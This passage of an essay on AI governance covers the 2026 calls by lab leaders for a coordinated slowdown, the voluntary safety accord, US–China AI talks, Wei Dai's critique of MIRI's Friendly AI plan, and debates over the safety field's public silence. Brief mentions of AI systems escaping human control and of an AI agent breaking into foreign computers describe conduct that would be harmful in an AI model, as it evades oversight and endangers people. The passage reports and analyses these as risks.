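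The appeals for a joint slowdown began on 12 September, when Amodei published the first part of his essay. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2022 that Facebook's laboratory would carry on if more careful ones stopped, and Facebook's owner, Meta, was not among the four.

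These executives sound like Alexander's fish farmers asking the government to make everyone run a filter. A farmer whose own filter is off can ask for that without hypocrisy. As Amodei put it in November, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He shares the old doubt about coordination between companies but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation.

American law may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition lawyers feared a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement between competitors. Companies that agree to make less of a product usually do so to raise its price, and a court might not accept safety as an excuse. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other obstacles, including profit, competition at home and abroad, and resistance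 from President Trump.

The accord that followed on 29 September committed Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Sceptics and optimists could both have expected it, so it should barely change anyone's mind. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an optimist would have put the chance of such an accord after a frightening summer at 90%, and a sceptic at 80%. The signing multiplies the odds that the optimist is right by 90/80, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the optimist gave a binding federal law by December a 20% chance and the sceptic gave it 2%. Such a law would have multiplied the optimist's odds by ten, but its absence multiplies the sceptic's odds by only 98/80, or about 1.2. Together, the signing and the absence of a law leave the odds almost unchanged.

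On 30 November the companies asked again, in more detail. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Ya Libnan also cited a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

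Amodei has another theory of how companies influence each other, which he calls a race to the top. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This resembles the coordination by custom that Grace described, since nobody has to sign anything. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought the effect was real, but said applicants might praise whatever they expected Anthropic to want to hear. He objected more strongly to the other half of the plan, in which Anthropic races towards superintelligence, because he thought this pushed others to race too. He thought a company could set a good example from second place, and that even the "top" of this race was woefully inadequate.

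### Did rival states talk?

The United States and China did talk about AI, and had begun before 2026. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went further in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which both describe a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The accounts differ mainly in what they call the subject, which is "super intelligence" in Washington's and AI in Beijing's.

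Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no working incident channel. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

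The military agreement is easy for both governments to make, because each is safer if its own commanders can overrule their machines. It would be harder to keep in a war fought faster than people can think, and nobody has described how either side would check that the other was complying. It also doesn't limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

Even an incident channel requires considerable preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably hire technical staff to run the system. His example of a likely trigger was an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring companies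 to report such incidents, so its weak regulation also limits its diplomacy.

Meanwhile the two governments kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. At the APEC summit there, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He said China was near enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

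Even Amodei's plan does not rely on Chinese consent. He wants Congress to combine regulation at home with stricter chip controls, and supports three bills for that purpose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chip controls could help or hurt. They may lengthen the American lead, but if they also make each country more afraid of the other winning, the leader may be no more careful than before.

Washington and Beijing have discussed AI, so anyone who said they never would was wrong. Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast was more careful. He did not expect the two governments to cooperate deeply before AI had caused any disasters, and nothing since contradicts him. Even governments that intended to race might hold talks and set up a hotline, if only to avoid an accidental war.

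### Was the race to build Friendly AI a mistake?

If governments were less hopeless than the early sceptics thought, the sceptics' strategy needs reconsidering. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money and one of the strategy's earliest critics, reopened the argument on LessWrong in 2025. In 2004 he had told SIAI that it might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI, and had also suggested studying how to make people more intelligent.

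Dai was criticizing MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a Friendly AI that would transform the world. In a video from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that somebody had to build one, and "'Someone' is us." By 2013 the institute was less sure. Under its new bylaws, it would build such a machine only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. Dai at first described the aim as taking over the world, then softened the phrase after other forum members objected.

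Dai thinks MIRI's plan to design a Friendly AI was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. His objection therefore isn't answered by the usual defence that trying was reasonable because nobody knew how hard alignment would be. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had to settle deep questions about ethics and decision-making for everyone, and could have missed dangers its members did not know how to recognise. He compared this with cryptography, where experts publish proofs that a code is secure and thousands of rivals look for mistakes, yet somebody may still find years later that a proof rested on a false assumption. Designing a Friendly AI is a much harder problem, and MIRI's plan allowed no comparable review.

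Dai had raised the point with Yudkowsky long before, asking who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

One commenter answered that a team should build such an AI only if it had a real solution, had checked it many times, and had found a fair way to decide how to use it. Dai replied that he knew of no written plan for such a process, and that speed and secrecy ruled out the kind of checking he would trust. MIRI's later conduct partly supports the commenter, since it did not build a powerful AI and admitted in 2020 that its research had largely failed. But MIRI never came near a design it believed in, so its restraint is little evidence of what it would have done with a flawed design that looked finished. Dai has the better argument on that question.

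Another commenter distinguished two decisions that Dai had treated as one. The first was the plan to build Friendly AI, which the commenter thought had hardly affected the race, because DeepMind pursued a different technical approach and probably did not regard MIRI as a competitor. The second was Yudkowsky's decision to talk about superintelligence in public, which the commenter thought had probably brought advanced AI closer by attracting people to it, but had also helped create the field of alignment. The commenter still leaned towards telling people about a danger to their lives, whatever the strategic effects.

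Dai's alternative also had problems. The same commenter pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on alignment, and that those who work on AI have mostly made it more powerful. More geniuses might bring both safe and unsafe AI closer without changing which came first. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who now hope to use a long halt for much the same purpose, but it is weaker there because a treaty would stop the new geniuses from working on more powerful AI in the meantime.

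Dai also claimed that MIRI's plan had made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money. A reader thought this plausible but asked for examples. Without one, such as a rejected grant application or a campaigner who gave up because MIRI's supporters argued against him, the claim remains a guess. It is easier to show that MIRI's supporters argued for the plan on LessWrong, and Dai thinks this is why his objections never became widely shared in the community. He wants people to use them again because they would still be reasons to doubt a company or government that claimed to have solved alignment.

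### Did they keep their views from the public?

Others accuse the movement of hiding its views. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop the AI race but publicly supported milder policies to seem reasonable and keep their influence. As a result, they said, politicians heard from experts that mild policies were enough.

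On the danger itself, the charge is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had been writing publicly since the early 2000s that AI could kill everyone. But the field hardly ever told the public that somebody should stop the companies, and as Grace found, its members hardly discussed that among themselves either. Some of them sincerely thought a halt was impossible or harmful, and it isn't lying to leave out an idea because you think it will fail. But someone who privately wants a halt and tells a senator that safety tests will be enough is at least misleading the senator.

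Soares made a gentler version of the argument in a June 2025 LessWrong post on courage in talking about AI danger. He urged people, even those working in policy, to say what they believed without shame. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they learn that extinction is an embarrassing idea if the speaker seems embarrassed, but often reply sensibly if it is presented as a sensible worry. He had found that serious people outside the field were willing to endorse his and Yudkowsky's book despite its title, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

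Endorsements are a biased sample, because a book's cover does not list the people who declined. MIRI's surprise at the public's reaction in 2023 is better support. But the autumn of 2026 shows the limits of plain speech. The heads of the largest AI companies told the public that their products might escape human control, with far more attention than MIRI ever had, and Congress had still passed no law by early December. (They may have been unusually poor messengers. Sacks could dismiss Amodei as a businessman protecting his market, which he could not easily have said of a charity.)

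### Could an earlier campaign have worked?

People who defend the field's earlier public silence say there was no audience before ChatGPT, but the evidence is mixed. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, and 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Asked about machines that could do most human work, 31% supported developing them and 27% were opposed. So there was an audience for caution four years before ChatGPT, though not a majority against building such machines, and people who answer a survey may not care much about the subject. The movement was spending millions of dollars a year by then and could easily have paid for a poll, so critics can fairly say the field assumed the public would not listen when it could have checked.

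The community could also have prepared more. Hibbard needed three days to write a draft regulation in 2003. MIRI's governance team published its treaty less than two years after the institute announced its new strategy. If anyone had done that work in the 2010s, the senators who asked for ideas in 2023 might have had a detailed proposal to consider, though nobody can say whether they would have adopted it.

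The defenders have a stronger case when they warn of bad early laws. A single data-centre chip now roughly reaches the threshold in Hibbard's rule. Applied literally, the rule would require hospitals and weather services that use such chips to seek exemptions or build machines that maximise smiles. Legislators can allow a threshold to be revised, as the AI Act does by giving the European Commission that power. But a law written before anyone had seen a large language model would probably have regulated the wrong thing, and its failure might have discredited later attempts.

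The claim that campaigning would have sped up the race is much harder to support. Its defenders can point to DeepMind's Legg, who is said to have first heard of general AI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. But Yudkowsky was then still urging people to build AI as fast as possible, and his audience was technologists. The story is good evidence that excitement attracts builders, but it is very little evidence of how voters or legislators would have reacted to warnings about AI.

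The opposite claim, that an early campaign would have slowed AI down, has no better support. Musk tried something like such a campaign in July 2017, when he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. He was already one of the most famous businessmen in the world, but no state passed a law on the most advanced AI for another eight years. This is one of the few tests of the claim, and it is a poor one because his speech had no bill, organisation or voters behind it.
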